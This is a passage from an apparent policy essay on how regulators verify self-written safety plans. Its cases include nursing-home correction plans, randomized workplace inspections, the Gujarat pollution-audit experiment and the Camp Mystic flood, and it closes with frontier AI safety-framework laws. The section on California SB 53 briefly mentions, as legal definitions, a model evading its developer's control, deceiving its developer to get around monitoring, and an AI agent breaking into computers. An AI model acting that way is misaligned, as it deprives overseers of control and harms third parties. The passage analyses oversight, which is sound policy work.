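| **Announced inspection** | Equipment and work on a day the firm has prepared for | Clean up, add staff or slow production for the day |
| **Unannounced inspection** | Ordinary work, for a few hours | Fix what inspectors usually look at and neglect the rest |
| **Drill** | Whether staff can carry out part of the plan | Choose an easy emergency and the best crew |
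| **Outside audit** | Records, equipment and measurements in more depth | Hire a lenient auditor, or correct only the paperwork |
| **Incident data** | Harm that has already happened and that someone reported | Discourage reporting, or be lucky |
| **Reports from staff** | Shortcuts and concealment that outsiders rarely see | Set up a hotline that staff are afraid to use |

Researchers have tested inspections and outside audits in large field studies. There is less evidence on the other checks, and most of it comes from government audits and individual cases.

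### Nursing homes and their correction plans

State agencies must inspect American nursing homes at least every 15 months. When they find a deficiency, the home normally has to submit a correction plan for approval, stating how and when it fixed or will fix the problem. For all but the mildest deficiencies, the agency must then verify the correction before it certifies that the home meets the standards of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. Serious deficiencies require a second visit. For others, the agency can do a desk review, for example by asking the home for training records or repair invoices.

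*CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019), from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, summarizes audits of nine state agencies. The auditors sampled 100 deficiencies at each agency. Two agencies had verified corrections as the rules required. The other seven lacked adequate evidence of having done so for 326 of their 700 sampled deficiencies. Officials at six of the seven said that, for less serious deficiencies, they routinely accepted a nursing home's correction plan itself as confirmation that the home complied.

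At one nursing home, a nursing assistant physically restrained a resident. The home wrote in its plan that it had dismissed the assistant and retrained the staff. The state agency had no record of the dismissal and no sign-in sheets from the training. The federal form requires the home's signature but no statement that the home will carry out the plan.

The seven agencies lacked evidence that homes had corrected 60% of the less serious deficiencies, but only 15% of the more serious ones, which the agencies had to check in person. Homes may have corrected some of these problems anyway, since the auditors examined the agencies' files and three agencies had lost documents through software faults. But an agency that accepts a plan as proof would not know whether the home had corrected anything.

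The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the state agencies, told auditors from the HHS Office of Inspector General that its rules allowed this for less serious deficiencies. The auditors disagreed, because CMS's own manual calls a correction plan the home's "allegation of compliance". CMS accepted their recommendations to improve its guidance. The evidence that the manual accepts also varies in strength. A sign-in sheet shows that staff attended a training session, but interviewing more than one of them, as the manual also suggests, would show whether they remember what it covered.

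### Random inspections

It is hard to measure whether inspections make workplaces safer, because inspectors often go where something has just gone wrong. About half of American workplace safety inspections follow a complaint or an accident. Injuries at these workplaces would probably have fallen after an unusually bad year even without an inspection.

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not inspected. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. The published 95% confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale.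 Converted to percentages, they show falls of about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or creditworthiness. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had not survived, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

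Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but a Department of Labor review classed it as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate", for two reasons. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the workplaces, so they had to construct a comparison group by matching employers on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The reviewers were reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

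The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that did use a lottery, with the full list available. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, describes 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, including factories, warehouses and nursing homes. The workplaces that the lottery chose for inspection between 2001 and 2010 should have differed from the rest only by chance. Those chosen had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the year of the inspection and the next three. About a fifth of them were never inspected, so the estimated effect of an actual visit was a reduction of 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The *p* value was 0.07, which the foundation called "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

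*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect from the federal programme, with 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. The longer period explains part of the gap. Another part may arise because 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. The researchers' working paper tried to correct for this. The 3% figure is safer to quote because the researchers had committed to that calculation in advance, but it probably understates what a visit achieves.

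Inspections look cheap even if the lower estimate of their effect is right. Each one cost the federal agency about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one. Neither figure includes what employers spent on repairs.

These studies measured the effect of a whole inspection, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from checking a firm's own safety plan. RAND's study of California's required safety programmes found that inspectors often asked only whether the document existed. Levine also noted that the California study did not measure how the threat of inspection affects uninspected workplaces.

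That threat is usually small, because agencies can inspect only a tiny proportion of the sites they oversee (The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, 2024). Johnson and colleagues estimated that the federal agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to pick the workplaces where a visit would help most. But if firms learned how the model worked, those with low scores could stop expecting inspectors. Keeping some visits random would preserve the threat and let the agency test the model's predictions.

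### Drills, injury figures and staff reports

A drill can show whether people can do what the plan says. Before the Marshall spill, a drill on a small, fast stream would probably have shown Enbridge that its crews had the wrong equipment. A drill on calm water would have gone well without revealing this. The choice of emergency matters as much as staff performance, so a regulator learns more if it chooses the scenario and the shift to be tested.

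Emergency plans are hard to judge without this kind of test. HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness* (2025) cites the deaths of nursing-home residents during Hurricane Ida as a reason to question how well state inspections oversee emergency preparations.

Injury figures cover every day of the year, unlike a visit, but they depend on someone reporting the injury. In the late 1980s, the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled afterward, according to Levine. Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims in California instead of employers' own injury logs to avoid mistaking better records for more injuries.

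Low injury figures can also lead a regulator to inspect the wrong workplaces. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, argued that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that fully comply with the rules, and misses firms that keep inaccurate records or have dangerous conditions that have not yet hurt anyone.

Injury rates vary by chance, so they can mislead even when everyone reports honestly. A small firm that averages one serious injury a year has about a 37% chance of having none in a given year. Levine gives the example of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers for good safety management but admit only those with below-average injury rates. Suppose 100 firms with average rates adopt the recommended methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have lower rates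 by chance, and only those firms can join. Members will then have lower injury rates than before, and lower than their industry's average, although the methods prevented no injuries.

Staff can report problems that an inspector would never see. Norway's regulator ordered the Goliat platform to stop production only after someone reported concerns. In the United States, residents, their families and health care workers can all complain about a nursing home, and state agencies must review every complaint.

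But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A mine with no reports could be very safe, or its miners could be afraid of punishment, like some of those Gunningham and Sinclair interviewed. Inspectors could learn more from private interviews like those in that study.

### Auditors who depend on the firm

An outside auditor has more time than an inspector to go through a firm's records and equipment. But Bateman reports in the New Zealand magazine Safeguard that Ben Hutchinson, a safety researcher who has studied audits with Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae, found that they were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster. The audits worked more as a source of comfort. This can happen when the auditor asks the firm mainly to fix paperwork, such as a missing signature or an out-of-date form. The firm can then make every correction without changing the machinery or the work.

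Auditors may also have a financial reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and send a report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, although the rules included some safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

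Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half at random to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

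- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, typically about 10 days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

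Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant that harms the lungs. The independent readings showed that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for most plants, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

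| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit** | 73% | 39% |
| **Independent particulate readings in the same range** | 19% | 14% |
| **Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit** | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the central fund paid them. The new system therefore changed how firms behaved, instead of simply attracting more honest ones.

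Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at the plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For a common measure of organic pollution in waste water, it was 203 milligrams per litre, while the legal limit was 30. The reduction came mainly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance.

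This result is less certain than the one on false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. They had reason to think the high readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut their pollution substantially but stayed over the limit.

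The new system also did nothing about plants that sent in no audit. Around 30% of plants submitted none in a given year under either system. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others risked a penalty.

### What made the checks work

The Gujarat experiment made all its changes at once, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. A plant can still offer a bribe to an auditor picked by the regulator if nobody repeats the readings. When the plant picks the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even if someone repeats the readings. Under either arrangement, an auditor paid too little to cover the laboratory fees will be tempted to invent the numbers.

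There is some evidence on the separate parts. Under the new system, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. It did not jump under the old system. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after an unexpected recheck of one of their plants. The researchers did not assign either change at random, so both findings are tentative.

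Even infrequent rechecks can be a serious threat to an auditor who invents readings. If someone repeats one visit in five at random, an auditor who invents the readings on ten visits has about a 90% chance of being rechecked at least once. A single mismatch proves little because pollution changes from week to week, so the researchers averaged the differences across several pollutants before setting an auditor's pay. Random rechecks could also have worked for nursing homes. A state agency that accepted most correction plans without a visit but revisited a random fifth of the homes would at least have learned how often homes did what their plans said.

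Whether a firm knows the date of a check in advance also matters, but neither the inspection studies nor the Gujarat experiment tested this separately. At Upper Big Branch, a few minutes' warning by radio was enough to defeat inspectors. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could have run its pollution controls only on the day of the audit. This could explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and those from surprise checks, but probably not most of it, because the gap nearly closed under the new system even though plants still knew the date. An announced visit may be good enough for many purposes if someone else might arrive unannounced soon afterwards.

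Accurate findings change a firm's behaviour only if the firm faces consequences for them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and those plants reduced their pollution most. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the same honest audits might have produced accurate figures without reducing pollution.

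Penalties are less useful for getting firms to make promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that had committed to police their own legal compliance. Sites were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them closely and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement backed by penalties. A nursing home's correction plan is the less reliable kind of promise, because the home makes it just after failing an inspection and may lose public funding if it refuses.

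## What goes wrong when the operator is small?

Most nursing homes, summer camps and small food businesses have no safety department. An owner or manager handles the plan alongside other duties, often with no training in the hazard, and the regulator may have a few inspectors for hundreds of sites. Camp Mystic, a Christian summer camp for girls in Texas, had 557 campers and 108 staff in July 2025, but one family ran it, and one man made most of its decisions about floods.

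### The inspection of 2 July 2025

The camp stood on the Guadalupe River in an area known as Flash Flood Alley. Texas licensed about 375 youth camps and tried to inspect each of them once between June and August, which works out at about 29 a week. An inspector came to Camp Mystic on 2 July. CBS News' *Camp Mystic disaster plan approved 2 days before Central Texas flood* reproduces the three questions about emergency plans on the inspection form:

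- Did the camp have a written plan for a disaster, serious accident, epidemic or fatality, and had it posted the plan in its office?
- Did it make staff and volunteers aware of the plan during training?
- Did it keep records of that training?

The inspector answered yes to all three questions. None of them mentioned evacuation, although the state's rules required a plan to include procedures for evacuating every occupied building. According to the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026), the state's camp inspectors were sanitarians, trained in matters such as clean water and waste. They had to check 86 criteria at each camp.

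"Camps are responsible for developing their own emergency plan," Lara Anton, a spokeswoman for the Texas Department of State Health Services, told ABC News (Romero 2025, *Texas floods*). The inspector had checked that Camp Mystic had posted its plans and trained its staff. Anton also said that inspectors did not assess the content of a plan and that the state did not obtain copies (Scripps News, *Camp Mystic passed a state inspection of its emergency procedures*).

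The CBS headline therefore overstates what happened by using the word "approved". British officials read an offshore safety case and question the operator about it before accepting it. The Texas inspector had only recorded that a plan existed, which is less than a desk review.

### A one-page plan

The plan was a single page of "Emergency Instructions", which the camp posted in its buildings and put in the counsellors' binders. In a flood, campers had to stay in their cabins unless the office told them otherwise. The stated reason was that all cabins "are constructed on high, safe locations." The camp also kept an emergency binder to show the state inspector each year, but its flood tab had the same text word for word. A loose checklist covered food supplies for one group of cabins.

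Some counsellors recalled that at their training in late June, someone told them not to worry about floods because "that's never going to happen", and Edward Eastland, a camp director, knocked on wood.

At 1:14 a.m. on 4 July, the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning that named Hunt, the nearest community. Edward's father Dick Eastland, the camp's co-owner and executive director, was awake and watching the weather. At about 2:30, counsellors from the two cabins nearest the river ran to the office to report water coming in. The Eastlands decided the water was running off the hillside and sent the counsellors back to soak it up with towels. Shortly after 3:00, Dick Eastland, Edward and a night watchman began evacuating the cabins nearest the river by car. Dick Eastland did not use the loudspeakers to tell everyone to walk to the higher ground very close by. At least 39 other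 adults were nearby, but nobody had assigned them a role in an evacuation.

Counsellors in four cabins kept their campers inside, as the plan required, until the water was too high for anyone to walk out. The flood killed 25 campers, two counsellors and Dick Eastland.

Unlike the workers in the Australian mines, the counsellors in these four cabins followed their written procedures. At least one counsellor at the camp looked in the binder for guidance during the flood. An inspector who checked only whether staff knew the plan and would obey it could have given the camp good marks.

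### Texas starts approving plans

The governor of Texas signed two camp safety laws on 5 September 2025. A camp must now submit its emergency plan to the state for approval, update it every year, train all staff and volunteers on it, explain to campers what to do in an emergency, and tell parents if any of its land lies in a floodplain. The laws also set some fixed requirements. With narrow exceptions, the state may not license a camp that has cabins in a floodplain, and every camp must have a weather radio and a warning system that reaches everyone on site.

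*Heaven's 27 Camp Safety Act / Youth CAMPER Act Implementation* (Stevenson, 2026) describes to state senators how the health department carried out the new review.

| | July 2025 | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the plan goes** | Posted at the camp, with no copy for the state | Sent to the state for approval |
| **Who looks at it** | A sanitarian, during a general inspection | Emergency planners, with a contractor doing the first review |
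| **What they check** | That the plan exists and staff have had training on it | 31 criteria for the plan's content |
| **Visits** | One a year | At least two, one of them before campers arrive |

Camp Mystic applied to reopen part of its property that had not flooded. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *Emergency Plan Deficiency Letter* (2026) lists gaps in 22 categories of the camp's new plan. The camp had not sent the required federal floodplain map. The plan had instructions for helping deaf campers evacuate at night, but none for campers who could not walk or see well. One passage referred to a section that did not exist.

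The new plan said that the camp "shall" install a warning system, keep weather radios and monitor alerts, but it never said that the camp was already doing so. It also said the camp would notify parents "if" any part of the campus was in a floodplain, though the owners should have known whether it was. Whoever wrote these passages seems to have turned the law's requirements into promises without describing the camp. Such text could pass a quick completeness check because it has a sentence on every required subject.

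Other items in the letter look less serious. The reviewers repeatedly complained that a section did not itself say who would call the emergency services or notify parents. Instructions that staff can find quickly matter at night, but a camp could answer this complaint by pasting the same paragraph into a dozen sections, and Stevenson reported that longer plans were not more effective. The department stated the limits of its review: it "does not verify operational capability, staff training, or real-world implementation".

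### The other camps

CBS News reported that all 174 camps that had submitted plans by then had received letters similar to Camp Mystic's. KPRC 2's *Most Texas camps await license approval* (2026) counted 363 camps on the state's active list on 24 April. By 12 May, only 18 were fully licensed, according to KPRC 2's *Only 18 Texas youth camps fully licensed weeks before summer* (2026). Stevenson later confirmed that every plan had needed more than one review.

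Texas's reviewers were stricter than the federal officials who approved Enbridge's spill plan after two weeks. But when every plan fails the first review, a failure does not show which camps are dangerous. A parent who read that a camp's plan was deficient could not tell whether the camp had left out a phone number or had no way to get children off a riverbank. The plans are confidential by law, although camps must give them to parents.

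The state also allowed for delay. A camp licensed in 2025 that applied for renewal by 31 March could operate in 2026 unless the state revoked its licence, according to a guide for parents from the Texas Department of State Health Services. These camps therefore did not strictly need approval to open. By the department's own account, which Stevenson gave to senators, staff had worked nights, weekends and holidays, and every qualified camp that applied on time had its licence by the start of its season.

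By 26 June, the state had licensed 299 camps, compared with 378 in 2025. Of the camps licensed in 2025, 107 had not reapplied. Some may have closed because they could not meet the new rules and others for unrelated reasons, but the department did not say how many of each. The law does its job when it closes a camp whose cabins cannot be made safe, but it does harm if paperwork is the reason a camp closes.

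### What happened to Camp Mystic

Camp Mystic withdrew its application on 30 April 2026, before the 45-day deadline for correcting its plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Camp Mystic drops summer reopening plan over outrage by families* (2026) quotes the camp as saying that no summer season should go ahead while families grieve and investigations continue. Cici and Will Steward, whose daughter Cile died in the flood, said the camp withdrew because the state was about to refuse the application. The state therefore never decided whether a corrected plan was good enough.

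In June, the investigating committees concluded that the camp's written plans had not complied with state rules even before the flood. The plans lacked procedures for evacuating each building in a flood, and the camp had not given each staff member a task. The plans also did not cover epidemics or fatalities, both of which the inspection form named. The inspector's "yes" was therefore wrong even by the form's own criteria, and someone who compared the single page with the form could have seen that.

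The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that lawmakers on the committees believed the 2025 laws had dealt with every deficiency in the report except the counsellors' inability to reach the camp's owners during the flood. The camp had taken away the counsellors' phones and had not given them walkie-talkies.

Some parents have sued state health officials for licensing the camp without making sure that it had an evacuation plan (Foxhall, *Texas agency finds Camp Mystic emergency plan insufficient*, 2026). The camp filed for bankruptcy in June and has proposed selling its property. A buyer would need a new licence and an inspection before running a camp there (Texas Public Radio, *Camp Mystic proposes selling Hill Country property in bankruptcy plan*, 2026). The Texas Rangers, the state's investigative police, are looking into possible manslaughter and other crimes. An affidavit alleges that the camp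 held no emergency drills or training (CBS News, *Texas investigators seek evidence of manslaughter, negligent homicide in 27 flood deaths*, 2026). Prosecutors had not charged anyone when these reports appeared in September.

When floods struck the same region again in July 2026, a Girl Scout camp evacuated and others prepared to use their safety plans (DeMotte and Duke, 2026, *At least 1 summer camp evacuates, others monitoring as life-threatening floods strike*). This is encouraging, but at least one camp on the Guadalupe had also moved dozens of campers to higher ground before the 2025 flood, under the old rules. After 28 deaths at Camp Mystic, many directors would probably have evacuated sooner under any law.

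### Nursing homes that complied on paper

Texas learned about its camps' plans from one disaster. *Gaps Continue to Exist in Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness and Response During Disasters* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, had compared compliance on paper with real emergencies more systematically. Inspection records showed that 92% of American nursing homes met the federal requirement for a written emergency plan and 72% met the requirement for training. Investigators then visited 24 homes that had been through floods, hurricanes or wildfires between 2007 and 2010. These homes' plans included only about half the tasks on a checklist the federal government recommended.

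The same problems appeared during the disasters. Transport contracts were unreliable, homes had not worked with local emergency managers, and some residents developed health problems. A bus contract can satisfy an inspector who checks the file, but in a hurricane several homes may need the same bus company on the same day. The study shows that a home could meet the legal requirement with a plan that left out much of what experts recommended, because the checklist was voluntary. The 24 homes were not a random sample, so the study cannot show how common each gap was nationally.

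A 2016 federal rule went further and required nursing homes to assess their own hazards and test their plans. Yet in 2021, as Hurricane Ida approached Louisiana, seven nursing homes with the same owner moved more than 800 residents to a warehouse in Independence. Conditions there became squalid, several residents died, and the state revoked the homes' licences. The homes had named the warehouse as their shelter in emergency plans filed with the state, so, as at Camp Mystic, following the plan contributed to the harm. An official who read one plan at a time could have thought the warehouse big enough for that home's residents. Seeing the danger required comparing the total number of residents from all seven homes with the toilets, beds and nurses the building would have.

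### Why small operators write weak plans

Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp studied small British food businesses in *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription, and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (2005). Under the law, these businesses were supposed to analyse their own hazards and decide how to control them. But owners waited for the inspector to find problems, and tended to think they complied as long as they had done whatever the inspector asked for at the last visit.

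If camp owners also believe that the inspector decides what is adequate, a careless inspection can miss a fault and also reassure them that their plan is good enough. Scripps News found that inspectors had recorded an emergency plan at Camp Mystic every year since at least 2021. An owner with that belief would take each report as confirmation that a one-page plan was enough. The camp's directors may not have thought this way, but the state gave them no reason to doubt the plan.

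Lack of expertise is the most obvious reason for weak plans, and it explains why small firms copy them. California's employers could buy a ready-made safety programme, and a camp can borrow another camp's plan or reword the statute. A template can remind the owner which subjects to cover, but it doesn't show which cabin floods first or where the children in it should go. Stevenson could not say how many Texas camps had worked with local emergency managers, and warned that some plans might not reflect what local services could do.

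Camp Mystic had expertise, however. Dick Eastland had served several terms on the board of the river authority and had helped set up a flood alert system after the flood of 1987. The committees concluded that if he had in mind a level of flooding at which the campers should leave, only he knew it. Large companies can have this problem too, but they usually have other managers who know the same hazard and can take over. At a family business, everyone may defer to the founder, and the plan in his head can seem better than a written one because it has worked before. No one had died in the cabins in earlier floods, and the state climatologist found only two flash flood warnings for the camp during camp seasons between October 2007 and July 2025.

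Rare inspections make each of these weaknesses harder to find. An official who visits once a year and has 86 items to check can't learn much about how one camp floods. British offshore officials can spend months on one safety case because there are only a few hundred installations and the operators pay for the assessment. A camp couldn't afford such fees, so its regulator needs quick checks that an ordinary inspector can do.

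### Rules, maps and drills

A fixed minimum rule requires the least judgment from a small operator. Under the new Texas laws, a camp owner doesn't have to judge whether children can safely sleep in a floodplain, because the state has decided that they can't. An inspector can check compliance against a map, and the rule protects campers even if nobody wakes up during a flood. The rule also specifies exactly what the owner must do, which fits Fairman and Yapp's finding.

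But fixed rules can be wrong for some sites, and they cover only the hazards that lawmakers have thought of. The Texas laws require every camp to have a fibre-optic internet connection plus a second broadband connection. Camp operators sued, arguing that fibre was unavailable or too expensive in much of rural Texas, and in May 2026 the state agreed not to enforce that part for the season. Stevenson has since suggested removing the word "fiber" but still requiring two connections. The same laws did not require camps to give counsellors a way to call for help, and Stevenson has asked legislators to consider requiring radios for them.

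A floodplain rule also depends on the map that defines the floodplain. A 2011 federal flood map placed most of Camp Mystic's riverside cabins in a special flood hazard area. The camp then submitted survey data, and in 2013 the federal government amended the map to remove about 15 of the camp's structures from that area. Texas no longer accepts such an amendment as a reason to allow a cabin in a floodplain.

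Site maps also make a plan specific. A useful map would show the elevation of each cabin, the walking route to higher ground, and which routes flood first. An owner cannot copy such a map from another camp, and a reviewer can check it against survey data without leaving the office. At Camp Mystic, it would have shown that most children were a short walk from safety. It might also have raised doubts about the recreation hall, where the first campers went. The hall stood only slightly higher than the cabins, and those inside survived by climbing to a balcony inches above the highest water.

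An inspector has to watch staff use a map to find out whether they can. Camp Mystic's fire instructions included an evacuation, with one counsellor in front of each group and two behind. The counsellors never rehearsed it with their campers, and seven cabins, including those with the youngest girls, had only two counsellors. A single practice would have shown that these cabins were a counsellor short. It would also have given the other adults a reason to ask what they were supposed to do.

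A drill at a camp costs less than one at an oil terminal, since the main task is to wake children and walk them uphill. Texas inspectors already visit while campers are on site. If they watched a drill at a randomly chosen fifth of the 299 licensed camps, they would see about 60 in a season, or fewer than five a week. Each camp would still need to practise at the start of every session, because new children arrive each time.

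The usual drill takes place on a dry afternoon and starts on the director's order, so it doesn't test the decision to evacuate. That decision went wrong at Camp Mystic, where nearly two hours passed between the flood warning and the first evacuation. An inspector could test it by handing the night watchman a mock flash flood warning and saying that the director is away. The watchman should know whether the warning alone is enough reason to start moving children, and how to reach every cabin.

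No study in Texas has yet compared these remedies. Keeping cabins out of the floodplain seems the most valuable one for floods, because it depends least on anyone's judgment at night. A camp still has to move children quickly in a fire or storm, or when a flood threatens cabins wrongly mapped as outside the floodplain. An unannounced drill started by the inspector is the most direct way to find out whether it can.

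## What do AI laws require of developers' safety plans, and who reviews them?

Since the flood at Camp Mystic, Texas state officials have been responsible for approving every camp's emergency plan. No official is responsible for approving the safety plans of the companies that build the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers write, publish and follow a safety framework. In the European Union, developers who sign a voluntary code send their frameworks to the regulator. In all four places, a developer can release a model before any official has decided whether its framework is good enough.

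| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who needs a framework** | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Essentially the same developers | The same developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| **What it must contain** | The developer's approach to ten subjects | The same as in California | The same ten subjects | How the developer assesses risks, which risks it accepts and how it reduces the others |
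| **Where it goes** | The developer's website | The developer's website | The developer's website | The EU AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| **Official approval** | None | None | None | None |
| **Who checks compliance** | Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General | An outside auditor each year, and the Attorney General | EU AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
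| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

### California's ten subjects

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer needs a safety framework only if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new laboratory could spend billions of dollars of its investors' money on a frontier model without needing a framework, because investment does not count as revenue. It would still have to publish basic facts about each model it releases and report serious incidents.

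The framework covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

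The developer must describe how it approaches:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- reducing the risks that the tests reveal
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
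- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

SB 53 lets the developer choose its approach. In an analysis of a 2025 draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the plans. A developer could set its danger threshold very high, or choose a weak safeguard, and still cover all ten subjects. SB 53 sets no minimum standard of the kind Braithwaite proposed.

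Unlike Massachusetts's toxics law, it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty, which is *P₂* in Coglianese and Lazer's model. But the penalty gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. For example, a company would find it hard to violate a framework that says it "may consider" delaying a release after a failed test, rather than that it "will" delay.

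A developer can also change its promises without anyone's agreement. If the change is material, the developer must publish it with a justification within 30 days. The text seems to allow a company to raise a threshold that a new model would have crossed, release the model, and publish its explanation a few weeks later. Edison and British offshore operators, by contrast, need their regulator's agreement before making a change.

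### What California's officials see

SB 53 requires developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They do not have to send their frameworks to the state. The office must review developers' incident reports, but the law does not require it to review frameworks.

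Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only in court. The grounds include breaking the framework, making a materially misleading statement about it, and failing to publish a "compliant" document. A framework that skipped one of the ten subjects would presumably not be compliant, so a judge could end up deciding whether one meets the law. The attorney general would first have to notice the problem in a public document from which the developer may have removed trade secrets and security details. (The developer must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.)

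Employees may be a better source of evidence. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who learns that the company skipped a test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

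The definition of a critical safety incident may also exclude some harmful events. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore never have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident that qualifies.

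The penalty is small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of that revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable product, though a court could find several violations, and a public lawsuit could hurt the company more than the fine.

### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks. Hochul announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first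 violation and $3 million for later ones.

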